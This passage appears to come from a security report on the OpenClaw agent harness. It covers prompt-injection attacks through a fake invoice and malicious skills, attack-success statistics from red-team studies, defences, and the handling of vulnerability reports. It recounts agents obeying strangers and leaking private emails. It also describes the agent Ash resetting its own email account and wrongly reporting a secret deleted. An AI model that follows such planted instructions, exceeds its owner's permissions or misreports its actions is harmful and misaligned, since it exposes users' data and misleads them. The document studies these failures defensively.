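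The short list of permitted changes that replaced it covers some prompt and model settings, and whether people must mention the agent in a group. If a developer adds a setting and forgets about the guard, the model cannot change that setting. This is a much better design because that mistake now makes the agent less flexible rather than less safe.

The guard covers only changes made through the gateway's own tool. The settings are in an ordinary file, which a command running under the operator's account can usually edit directly. The guard therefore also needs a sandbox or a restriction on commands, and the defaults include neither. The guard also doesn't stop the agent from editing the workspace files that hold its standing instructions and memory.

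### One malicious email under two sets of settings

This example assumes that the model obeys the fake invoice's hidden instruction to send the operator's bank statements to an outside address. The strict settings below combine the OpenClaw guide's hardened baseline with two of its other recommendations, a sandbox and a separate account for the mail agent.

| Control | Default settings | Strict settings |
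|---|---|---|
| Pairing and allowlists | No effect, because the operator made the request | No effect, for the same reason |
| Labels around outside text | The model sees a warning and ignores it | The same |
| Tool policy | The agent has tools that can open the statements | **The attack stops here:** the agent has no file or command tools |
| Approval prompts | Commands run without asking | The harness refuses all commands |
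| Sandbox | Off, so the agent can reach the operator's files | On, with only the bills folder inside |
| Secret references | No effect, because a bank statement is not a password | The same |
| Separate gateway and account | None, so the statements are within reach | The mail agent's account cannot open them |
| Guard on settings | No effect, because the attack changes no settings | The same |

Under the default settings, nothing stops the attack once the model follows the attacker's instructions. The tool policy in the strict settings blocks it, and even without that policy, either the sandbox or the separate account would have kept the statements out of reach.

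But the agent can no longer file the invoices either, because that requires a file tool. Most operators would restore the tool and restrict it to the bills folder. The bank statements would still be safe, but the agent could send the stranger a year of bills, which it must read to do its job. The operator might not see an approval prompt, because OpenClaw's prompts mainly cover commands and the agent could send the bills through a messaging tool.

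Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* makes this complaint about the whole product. The security company recommends running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data, and doubts that even experienced organisations can configure the agent safely and still get useful work from it. That doubt seems too strong for an agent with one narrow job, but fair for one that handles all of somebody's correspondence.

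### Agents of Chaos

The best-known test of OpenClaw took place in February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed one. Each had an email account, lasting memory and its own virtual machine, and received messages from several people on Discord, a chat service.

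The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often failures occur. They point out that one concrete case is enough to show that a weakness exists. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

Most of the attackers just asked for what they wanted. People who did not own the agents told them to run commands, move files and hand over private emails, and the agents mostly complied. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails from an agent called Ash, followed by the full text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, then disclosed the number when asked for the whole email. The agents refused some requests that looked plainly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files.

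Ash also destroyed its own email set-up. A researcher had told it a secret by email and wanted the message gone. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole account on its machine, asked for confirmation and went ahead. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

Steinberger objects on the OpenClaw website that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what users get out of the box. He notes that they later added a short acknowledgement about the guardrails.

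The current version of the paper largely supports him on the facts. Shapira and colleagues state that, in contrast to the default settings, the agents had unrestricted command access, no limits on tools and, in some cases, administrator rights. They also say they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to the agent, and they call their setup a "homebrewed" multi-user system. The original version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) did not say that the settings differed from the defaults, but it did call the system an early prototype and said the aim was not to criticise an unfinished product.

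Steinberger's complaint is less convincing on two points. The agents ran in isolated virtual machines, which protected the researchers' own computers, although little inside each machine restricted the agent. Also, an April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running commands without approval as "now the default host behavior", which suggests that the project may have loosened the setting after the study.

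The email disclosures, which did not depend on administrator rights, happened because people who did not own the agents could talk to them, and the models were poor at judging who was entitled to what. Agents on both models carried out strangers' requests. This is good evidence for putting identity first, since pairing would have blocked most of the conversations, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that only its owner can message and that reads one malicious email.

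### How often planted instructions succeed

Li, Hu and colleagues published the most detailed figures for agents of this type in *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026). They used a model to generate attacks, along with the fake websites and files each attack needed, and selected 330 cases. They then ran seven harnesses at default settings with up to four models.

Most of the cases fall into two groups of 150. In the poisoning cases, the agent meets a planted instruction in a file or on a web page during a normal task, and the attack succeeds if the agent copies it into its own memory, standing instructions or skills. In the harmful-action cases, the instruction is already in one of those places, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. The table gives averages across the models, along with how often the agent finished the user's task. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both coding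 agents, each ran with one model on 60 cases per group.

| Harness | Poisoning succeeded | User's task done | Harmful action succeeded | User's task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |
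| Codex | 65.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

The choice of model mattered, but no model was safest on every measure. In OpenClaw, poisoning succeeded in 54.7% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.7% with GPT-5.4 and 81.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For harmful actions, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 44.7%, while Gemini's was 72.0%.

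The harness mattered more. With GPT-5.4 as the model, poisoning succeeded in 64.7% of cases in OpenClaw, 11.3% in ZeroClaw and 9.3% in SeClaw. So a harness can do a lot to contain a model its developers did not make. But the protection does not carry over to every model. In ZeroClaw, poisoning succeeded in less than 20% of cases with GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, but in 63.3% with DeepSeek.

These rates do not measure the chance that a typical malicious email works. Li and colleagues kept cases that had succeeded in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which inflates the figures for OpenClaw, especially with DeepSeek, and may make the other harnesses look better by comparison. The attacks were also unusually effective. In AgentDojo, an older set of tests, no more than 1% of attacks worked on either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. SeClaw, which had the lowest attack rates, appears to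 come from the same laboratory as the test, and some of the researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes NemoClaw.

The fake invoice is a simpler attack because it is meant to do its damage in the same conversation. Li and colleagues tested 30 such cases. The attack succeeded in seven of them against Codex (23.3%) and five against Claude Code (16.7%).

Other tests give rates between those extremes. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (June 2026), attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 37% of the time with GPT-5.2, 35% with Llama 4 Maverick and 31% with DeepSeek-R1. Between 7% and 10% of runs went wrong without an attack, so the injections account for somewhat less than these rates. Defences lowered the rates, but not to zero.

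*INFUSE* (2026) covers agents in general and includes 21,532 runs without added defences. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded according to a model that judged the outcomes, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. The models hardly ever refused outright, and even the most resistant did so in no more than 1% of runs.

Attackers can easily send more emails, so a success rate of one in five understates the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, since an identical copy of a failed email will probably fail too, but an attacker can vary the wording.

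*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026) measures this effect on a very small open-weight model, using 174 prompts with two samples of each. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the chance of at least one success in ten varied attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%. OpenClaw's maintainers tell operators not to give tools to models this weak, and a stronger model would do better. But even with a stronger model, a defence that works most of the time fails against someone who can keep trying.

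### Designs that do not rely on the model's judgement

If a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, the harness can try to keep them apart. The simplest way is to label text from outside. OpenClaw puts markers around emails and web pages, and strips out special codes that could make outside text look like part of the system's own messages. Stripping the codes fixes a vulnerability in some self-hosted set-ups, but the markers work only if the model takes them into account. Xu and Chen class most existing defences at this stage the same way, as attempts to separate trusted from untrusted text by filtering, marking or structuring the prompt.

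A stronger method is to have a different agent read the untrusted text. The OpenClaw guide suggests using a reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, to summarise an email for the main agent. A planted instruction can mislead the reader agent, but that agent can't send anything. The instruction may still survive in the summary. The harness can reduce this risk by accepting only fixed fields from the reader agent, such as a supplier, an amount and a date. That works for invoices, but a letter from a solicitor would lose most of its meaning.

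The harness can also track where information came from, a technique called taint tracking. It marks everything from the email as untrusted and keeps the mark when the agent copies or uses that text. When the agent tries to send the bank statements, the harness detects that the address came from an untrusted email and blocks the message or prompts the operator. This check doesn't depend on how the model judges the email. But the harness can't distinguish the attack from many legitimate requests. If the plumber writes from a new address to ask for a receipt, the reply also goes to an address taken from an email.

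NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source environment for running agents. The operator writes a policy that lists the files the agent can use, the network addresses it can contact and the programs it can run. OpenShell enforces the policy outside the agent's own process, so manipulating the model does not change what the policy allows. NVIDIA's NemoClaw package runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell.

In the invoice example, such a policy would stop the agent from uploading the bank statements to an unknown website. But the agent could still email them to anyone if the policy allows access to both the statements folder and the mail service.

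This may partly explain why NemoClaw did only moderately better than OpenClaw in the tests by Li and colleagues. The Gemini runs failed in NemoClaw because one of OpenClaw's safety checks blocked the internal address NemoClaw uses to reach the model. On the three models that worked in both, poisoning succeeded in 56% of cases in NemoClaw and 69% in OpenClaw. A poisoned agent writes to its own memory and instruction files, and an agent with lasting memory normally needs write access to them.

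The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% in OpenClaw to 51% in NemoClaw on the same three models. The share of users' tasks completed also fell by 17 percentage points, from 71% to 54%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the agent getting less done, but the published averages are not enough to tell. Both harnesses ran at their default settings, and an operator who wrote a tighter policy for one job might see fewer harmful actions and more completed tasks.

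The other harnesses also improved security but completed fewer tasks. In the poisoning cases, ZeroClaw reduced successful attacks by 39 percentage points compared with OpenClaw and completed 6 points fewer tasks. SeClaw reduced attacks by 53 points but completed 26 points fewer tasks. ZeroClaw's tradeoff looks good for most people, while SeClaw's would suit an agent with access to something very valuable.

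The calculations in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* favour checks outside the model much more strongly. Over ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success came out at 30.7% for one design and 7.7% for another, compared with 99.5% for a warning in the prompt. The first two figures depend on assumptions about how the checks behave, because the experiment did not run any of them against a real model. NemoClaw's results suggest that the gains would be smaller in practice.

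An operator can get much of the benefit without any of these systems by limiting what an agent can do. The invoice agent has to read strangers' emails and save files in one folder, but it only needs to message its owner. If the harness blocks messages to anyone else, a hidden instruction to send the bank statements to a stranger cannot easily succeed.

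## Finding and repairing flaws in public code

A sandbox or tool policy can contain a manipulated model only if the code behind it works. OpenClaw's developers publish that code, and AI has made it easy for anyone to search it for flaws. Whether publication makes the agent safer depends on who finds a flaw first and how soon the maintainers release a fix.

### Why openness might make no difference

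In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson argued that openness helps attackers and defenders equally unless something favors one side. He based this on reliability-growth theory, which engineers use to predict how quickly testing makes software more dependable.

Suppose a random test triggers a particular flaw with a small probability ε. That flaw survives t tests with a probability of about e^(−εt). Testers soon find the flaws that are easy to trigger, and flaws that almost nothing triggers add little to the danger. Most of the remaining danger comes from flaws with ε close to 1/t, and adding everything up gives, over a wide range of t:

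E ≈ K/t

Here E is the probability that the next test hits a flaw, t is the amount of testing so far, and K reflects the quality of the original code. To halve E, testers have to double t.

In an example where K = 1 and testing is measured in hours, testers with the source code have spent 10,000 hours on a program. An attacker who also has the source then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in the next hour. If nobody has the source, and searching is four times as slow as a result, the testers' 10,000 hours achieve only what 2,500 hours would with the source, so more flaws remain. But the attacker is also four times as slow, so the chance per hour is still 1 in 10,000.

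The two effects cancel only if secrecy slows both sides, but a company that closes its code can still read it. If its own staff spend the 10,000 hours searching with the source code and attackers search without it, the attacker's chance falls to 1 in 40,000 per hour, which is the advantage Cal.com hopes for. By the same formula, an open project does better than that company if openness brings in more than four times as much searching by people who report what they find.

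Anderson expected the company's advantage to fade because a popular product's many outside testers, who also lack the source code, soon do far more testing than its staff. The factor of four is also uncertain. He later cited an estimate of three to five for mature software, made long before AI models could analyse compiled programs.

In that later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he set out the conditions it needs. There must be many independent flaws, testers must find them at random, and someone must fix each one as soon as it turns up. He did not think real software met these conditions. He meant the result to show where to look for differences between open and closed systems.

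OpenClaw fails most of the conditions, starting with the independence of its flaws. Its 15 chat connections each had their own code for checking senders, and Suwansathit and colleagues found the same weakness recurring among them. Anyone who reads an advisory about one connection can try the same attack on the other 14. Flaws in real software are often related in this way. Ozment's *Software Security Growth Modeling* applied seven reliability-growth models to 54 months of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, and the models passed the tests of fit only after flaws that depended on others were removed.

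OpenClaw is also growing very fast, and Anderson expected newly added code to account for most of the unreliability in a growing program. New code has had hardly any testing, so t is close to zero for much of the program, however many people have studied the rest.

Even if openness helped both sides equally, attackers could still have the advantage. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of searching to find on average. An attacker needs to find just one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so there is a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

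If AI makes both sides in this example a thousand times faster, the attacker initially needs one hour to find a flaw. The defender's million hours now uncover about 63% of the flaws, but fixing them all only raises the attacker's time to 2.7 hours. If the defender searches for ten million hours and every flaw found is fixed, about 45 flaws remain and the attacker needs some 22,000 hours. Faster searching can therefore favour defenders a great deal, provided that they find nearly all of the million flaws and somebody repairs them.

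### Who pays for the search

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* describes the project as a labour of love, with no bug bounty and no budget for paid reports. Outsiders have searched the code for flaws anyway, some of them to advertise what they sell.

AISLE is a company whose AI system looks for flaws in code and helps to fix them. According to its co-founder Stanislav Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, the company had found 15 of the 73 flaws OpenClaw had disclosed by mid-February 2026, after a couple of weeks of work on the project. One of the 15 was critical, nine were high severity and five were moderate. The next most productive reporter had found nine.

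The critical flaw was in an extension that lets people phone the agent. The extension was supposed to accept only approved numbers, but it compared just the last digits and accepted an empty caller ID. An anonymous caller could therefore reach the agent and its tools. Most of AISLE's other findings were also ways to get past identity checks. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, an attacker could use an approved person's display name.

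Fort's post is an advertisement, but anyone can count the public credits on the advisories. The post is good evidence that automated search finds serious flaws in a young agent, but weaker evidence of how efficiently it does so, because Fort gives no figures for computing power or false alarms.

AI companies have since begun to pay for searches of open code. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme of the same name with the security firm Trail of Bits. Each project that joins gets a week of a Trail of Bits engineer's time and access to OpenAI's products. In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner for open-source projects, according to *Claude Helps Secure Open Source as Anthropic Offers Free Vulnerability Scanning* (Paganini, 2026). Anthropic had earlier offered such projects its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as Daniel Stenberg, founder of the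 data-transfer tool curl, described in a May 2026 post quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

These offers break the symmetry in favour of open code. Cal.com's chief executive complained that he could not get the model he feared attackers would use, while the free programmes are for open-source projects. But the companies funding them can withdraw the money, and Trail of Bits asks for applications from people who maintain "something the world depends on". OpenClaw qualified, but an open agent with a few hundred users probably would not, even though attackers can scan its code just as easily.

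### Who reads the reports

When searching for flaws takes little effort, people also submit many bad reports, which maintainers have to read. curl started paying for reported flaws in April 2019 and stopped on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). People were using AI to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said in its notice that bounties gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

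Stenberg had tried gentler measures first, which he listed in a talk covered by LWN. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little.

Yet AI was also finding real flaws in curl. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a news story quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But a bad report takes a minute to generate and may take an hour to refute. Ending the bounty removes one reason to send bad reports but risks losing some good ones. It would not have helped OpenClaw, which never paid for reports and still got a flood of them. Steinberger says on the OpenClaw website that people send them because every published flaw in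 such a famous project is "a career trophy".

The maintainers now sort reports by written rules. Pieced together from the OpenClaw policy and Steinberger's account, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. They check that the report is complete. It should name the exact file, function and lines, the version tested, the harm and a suggested fix. Maintainers give low priority to reports without steps for reproducing the problem.
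2. They look for duplicates and may close a later or poorer report in favour of the best early one.
3. They check whether the report shows someone crossing a documented trust boundary. An anonymous caller who gets through to the agent has crossed one. An operator who turns on a setting marked "dangerous" and then suffers for it has not.
4. They reproduce the attack on the latest version. For the phone flaw, this would mean calling without a number and seeing whether the agent responds.
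5. They settle the severity, write and test a fix, release it, and publish the advisory.

Trail of Bits gives other projects similar advice in *Introducing Patch the Planet*. It says that matching duplicates is easy to automate, but false alarms and inflated severity are harder to handle because models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. Project-specific documentation helped most. At pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, a written security policy greatly reduced the models' false alarms. This supports OpenClaw's decision to write down its trust model, since reporters and their AI tools can consult it before sending a report.

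On the OpenClaw website, Steinberger gives the totals for 10 January to 30 April 2026. The middle row of this table was calculated by subtraction from his other figures.

| Severity on GitHub | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| Everything else | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 54% |
| All | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 57% |

That is about twelve reports a day. If each took a maintainer half an hour to read, reading them would take six hours a day, not counting fixes. Steinberger writes that an advisory used to mean stopping all other work, which was annoying when it happened five times a year but is impossible at fifteen a day.

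He concludes from the top row that reports rated closer to critical are more likely to be nonsense. The table may exaggerate this effect. A genuine report moves to the middle row if maintainers downgrade it from critical to high before publishing it, but they have little reason to correct the rating of a report they are about to close. Still, 95 false critical reports are a heavy burden, because maintainers cannot safely put off checking a critical report.

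### What "invalid" means

The maintainers decide what counts as a flaw, so a closed report is not necessarily a false one. Some reports describe code that does not exist. Others describe real behaviour that the project considers intended, repeat an earlier report, or concern a real flaw but lack the required evidence. The policy lets maintainers close all of these. Steinberger does not break down the 746 closed reports, and outsiders cannot check them because they stay private.

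The examples he quotes are convincing. One reporter complained that plugins execute code, though they are designed to do so. Another found that someone who already has the access token can do harm, as is true of any program with a login.

The definition has also changed. An earlier version of the OpenClaw policy excluded reports of exposure to the public internet, use against the documentation's advice, and prompt injection attacks. A later version has ten exclusions. The additions include commands that run directly on the host when the sandbox is off, and attacks by one operator of a shared gateway on another.

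A longer list of exclusions makes more reports invalid without making the software any safer. But the later version accepts reports of prompt injections that also cross a boundary, while the earlier one excluded prompt injection altogether. Most of the new exclusions follow from the project's rule of one trust boundary per gateway.

The OpenClaw policy's exclusion for the agent's memory files is hard to defend. It treats these files as trusted on the grounds that anyone who can edit them must already have crossed the boundary around the operator's machine. But the agent edits them too, and in tests by Li and colleagues, planted instructions often got it to do so. A stranger may therefore be able to write to a trusted file by sending an email, and the maintainers could close a report that proved this under the policy.

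*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) provides a rough outside check on the maintainers' strictness. The study collected 358 public issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub page. Two people reviewed each issue independently, a third settled disagreements, and they kept 180 that described a concrete security concern. These reviewers, who had no stake in the project, rejected about half of the issues, compared with the 57% of private reports that the maintainers closed. The two sets differ too much for a precise comparison, but the maintainers' rate does not look suspiciously high.

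### What outside reviewers found

Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw under Patch the Planet and finished by September 2026. Its engineers searched for flaws with OpenAI's Codex and reviewed the results themselves. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws, recorded in 27 private advisories. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The maintainers fixed everything that needed action and released the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and in a long-term support release, 2026.7.33.

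ClawBeat lists four recurring causes, all easy mistakes to make in a program that works over many steps. The examples here are illustrations.

- Permissions got lost between steps. A colleague who may only read files asks the agent for a report, the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, and the second agent runs without the restriction.
- The same thing had several internal names. A rule blocks a user under one name, but another part of the program knows that user by a different one.
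- The harness checked one thing and acted on another. It approves a file, and by the time it opens the file, the name points somewhere else.
- Access continued after someone had revoked it. An operator removes a former employee at noon, but a task that the employee started at eleven keeps running with the old permissions.

The last of these matters more for agents than for most software. A web application usually checks permissions on each request, which is over in a second. An agent may work for hours on one instruction, so the harness has to keep checking permissions throughout.

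Ten of AISLE's 15 findings in February were high or critical severity, compared with two of Trail of Bits' 24 in September. This drop is encouraging, though it may partly reflect differences in judgement, because different people found and rated the flaws. Even so, an audit by a strong team with the latest tools is much better evidence of improvement than the number of reports a project receives. The audit does not test OpenClaw's definition of a flaw, however. According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits checks its findings against each project's own documentation and threat model, so the 24 probably exclude behaviour that OpenClaw calls intended.

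Besides the GitHub issues, Akhond and colleagues searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw. Two open-weight models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers labelled each report with entries from CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and counted 521 weaknesses of 59 types. The GitHub issues contained 192 of these weaknesses, of 41 types, and the other 329 came from the Reddit posts.

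A label means that someone reported evidence of a weakness. The researchers did not try to exploit the reported weaknesses, and some of the Reddit posts describe badly configured installations whose code may have been fine. The 521 is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws OpenClaw's code contains. It is more useful as a record of what goes wrong for users, including problems that would never become an advisory. For example, one user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

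All these sources point to the same weak spot, access control. Access control failures made up 35.3% of the weaknesses that Akhond and colleagues counted and most of AISLE's findings. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 240 involved the gateway or the chat connections, which control who can reach the agent. This agreement is more useful than any of the totals for deciding what to fix first.

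### Repair is slower than discovery

Trail of Bits publishes a running tally of results from Patch the Planet. By early November 2026, its engineers had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. They had written fixes for 679 of them, and the projects had accepted fixes for 472, or 23% of all the issues reported. The 1,376 issues without a fix, about two thirds of the total, were confirmed but still waiting for a patch, even though the projects had professional engineers to help them. Trail of Bits wrote after the first week that finding the bugs "is now the easy part".

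Anderson's last condition, that someone fixes every flaw as soon as it turns up, fails here because AI speeds up finding flaws far more than fixing them. If maintainers and attackers run similar models on the same code, they may find many of the same flaws. Finding a flaw first then does little to help maintainers if the fix takes three months.

Some maintainers fix flaws very quickly. aiohttp is a Python networking library whose maintainers wrote and merged fixes for eight privately reported flaws within hours. OpenClaw also fixed the flaws Trail of Bits found in it before the project described them in public. The backlog therefore depends partly on staffing, and OpenClaw's corporate backers give it more help than most projects get.

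Models can also write fixes, but not reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Their repairs often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

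The experiment used only six flaws, chosen to be difficult, and stronger models have come out since it began in May 2026. The researchers also work for 1Password, a security company, and they recommend close supervision by skilled engineers. Patch the Planet works that way, and one maintainer in the programme wrote that its working patches needed only minor changes. So AI probably speeds up repairs when an expert checks the result, but the number of experts then limits how many repairs get done.

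Fixing flaws one at a time can also miss the danger they pose together. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high in its advisory, that an attacker could combine to run commands on the operator's machine without logging in. They blame the way each part of the harness made its own decisions about trust, and would rather have the harness enforce trust in one place. A maintainer who repairs one part may leave the same mistake in another, and nobody reading a single report would see that the three flaws are critical together.

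Developers can also reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach, which protects against flaws nobody has found. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to do this in 25 open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic set Claude on 25 open-source projects and it found 493 flaws*). Most of the 493 "flaws" in the headline were places where a program exposed more than it needed to. Claude found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without any warning, 94 of which switched off a protection. In one that had been there for 21 years, a server set to accept only clients with a certificate would accept anyone if the administrator also turned on a setting meant only to delay the check.

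An agent harness with hundreds of settings is likely to have this kind of mistake. The approach also suits a project with few experts, because one change that puts a component behind a login lowers the severity of every undiscovered flaw inside it. OpenClaw's developers did something similar when they moved features from the core into plugins.

### How soon attackers follow

The figures on attackers' speed differ, mainly because they measure different things. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) cites a report by Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* uses the company's own list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports figures from Rapid7, another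 security company, which uses the equivalent list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, cited by Suzu Labs | Mean time to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2026 report) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to its list | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7, cited by Infosecurity Magazine | Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |

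A negative mean is possible because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Suzu Labs concludes that this is now routine, but an average alone cannot show that, because a few flaws exploited months early can pull it below zero. In VulnCheck's data, 23.43% of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025.

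For the other three quarters, the first evidence of exploitation came after publication, so a fix ready that day could have protected anyone who installed it quickly. But the time available for patching is getting shorter. The full version of VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) cites a new CISA directive that recommends patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

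All of these figures count only flaws known to have been exploited, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely any given flaw is to be attacked. VulnCheck found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held roughly steady at about 200 in the half-year. Rapid7, by contrast, found that exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software, because agents are too new to have much of a record.

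OpenClaw's maintainers try to release a fix before they publish the details of a flaw. For one flaw in GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, the fix came out in April, in version 2026.4.24, and the details came out on 28 May. Operators had at least four weeks to update before an attacker could read a description. For another flaw made public that day, the fix came out in May, in version 2026.5.27, so operators had less time, possibly almost none.

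Openness makes this delay less useful. Anyone can read the corrected code as soon as the maintainers merge it, and a model can check whether each change resembles a security fix. A closed-source company can hide a fix among other changes in a compiled update. Attackers can compare the old and new compiled versions too, but that takes more work.

It is harder to say how often attackers have used flaws in OpenClaw's own code. The incidents Fort listed in February were of other kinds, and an attacker could take advantage of any of them without finding a new flaw in the harness. Researchers had found over 42,000 installations open to the public internet, most with unsafe default settings. People had uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, and a breach at Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, had exposed 32,000 agents' credentials.

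This gives some support to the maintainers' view that identity and settings matter most. But for OpenClaw, the claim that public code gets repaired faster than attackers exploit it is still neither proven nor disproven. The advisory totals and audit summary don't record whether anyone had used a flaw before its repair, and a victim whose agent quietly leaked a password may never find out which flaw was responsible.

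### What a falling number of reports shows

Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw website that the number of incoming reports dropped significantly as the project hardened the system. Published advisories also slowed, after a peak in late February. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 73 from 31 January to 16 February (about four a day), 150 in the rest of February (twelve or thirteen a day), and 247 from March to 15 April (about five a day).

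Anderson's formula predicts this kind of decline. If people keep searching the same code at a steady pace and the maintainers fix what they find, discoveries become rarer. But reports also become rarer when people lose interest, when a stricter policy puts them off, or when researchers move on to a newer agent. The February peak came just after OpenClaw became famous, so some decline would have been likely even if the code had stayed the same.

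A falling total can also hide changes in where researchers look for flaws. Between February and April, the share of advisories about OpenClaw's checks on commands fell from 24.2% to 16.4%, though their number rose from 46 to 77. Meanwhile, advisories about chat connections more than tripled, from 35 to 119. This was probably because researchers had noticed that a mistake in one connection tended to appear in others, not because the connections had become three times worse.

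Overlap between separate searchers' findings is more informative. If two independent teams keep reporting the same flaws, few probably remain, at least of the kind they can find. In February, Fort's table of contributors added up to only 75 credits for 73 advisories, so hardly any flaw had more than one finder. This suggested that many more flaws remained, and 150 followed in the next twelve days. The evidence is imperfect because maintainers may close a duplicate report without crediting the second finder.

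In late September 2026 stack.watch listed new flaws in ClawHub. One let people who had published a skill for an organisation regain control of it after the organisation had revoked their access. This flaw resembles one Trail of Bits had found in the agent. The project runs ClawHub itself, so its developers had been able to install the fix on the live service on 11 September.

A decline in reports would be much more informative if OpenClaw also published how much searching had been done. Trail of Bits or AISLE could run the same search with the same budget on each major release, and count flaws in old code separately from flaws in new code. If the search found fewer flaws in the old code each time, the repairs would be working. If it kept finding as many flaws in the new code as before, the developers would be adding flaws as fast as others removed them.

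## Policing extensions written by strangers

Fixing the harness doesn't stop a malicious skill, because the operator chooses to install it. OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, lets strangers publish skills and plugins, and criminals were using it to spread malware within weeks of OpenClaw becoming famous. The registry has also grown too big for anyone to read. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June (*After the Party*, 2026).

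### Why skills are hard to check

A skill can do harm without containing any code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for validation. A virus scanner has nothing to match, because the whole attack is an ordinary instruction in English. The agent is also likely to obey, because a skill's instructions are there for it to follow. When a planted instruction arrives in an email, the harness can at least label the text as untrusted.

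A skill acts with the agent's permissions. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills for signs of twelve powers, such as running commands, using passwords and deleting files. They found signs of at least one power in 85% of the skills, and signs of running commands in 58%. A registry can't refuse every skill that needs powerful access, because most skills need it.

A skill's access should fit its purpose, and deciding whether it does takes judgement. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, describes a skill that copies meeting notes to the operator's disk, using the login of a notes app already on the computer. One scanner gave it a risk score of 100. The registry still passed it as clean because it does what it claims to do. A skill that sent the same notes to a stranger would need much the same access.

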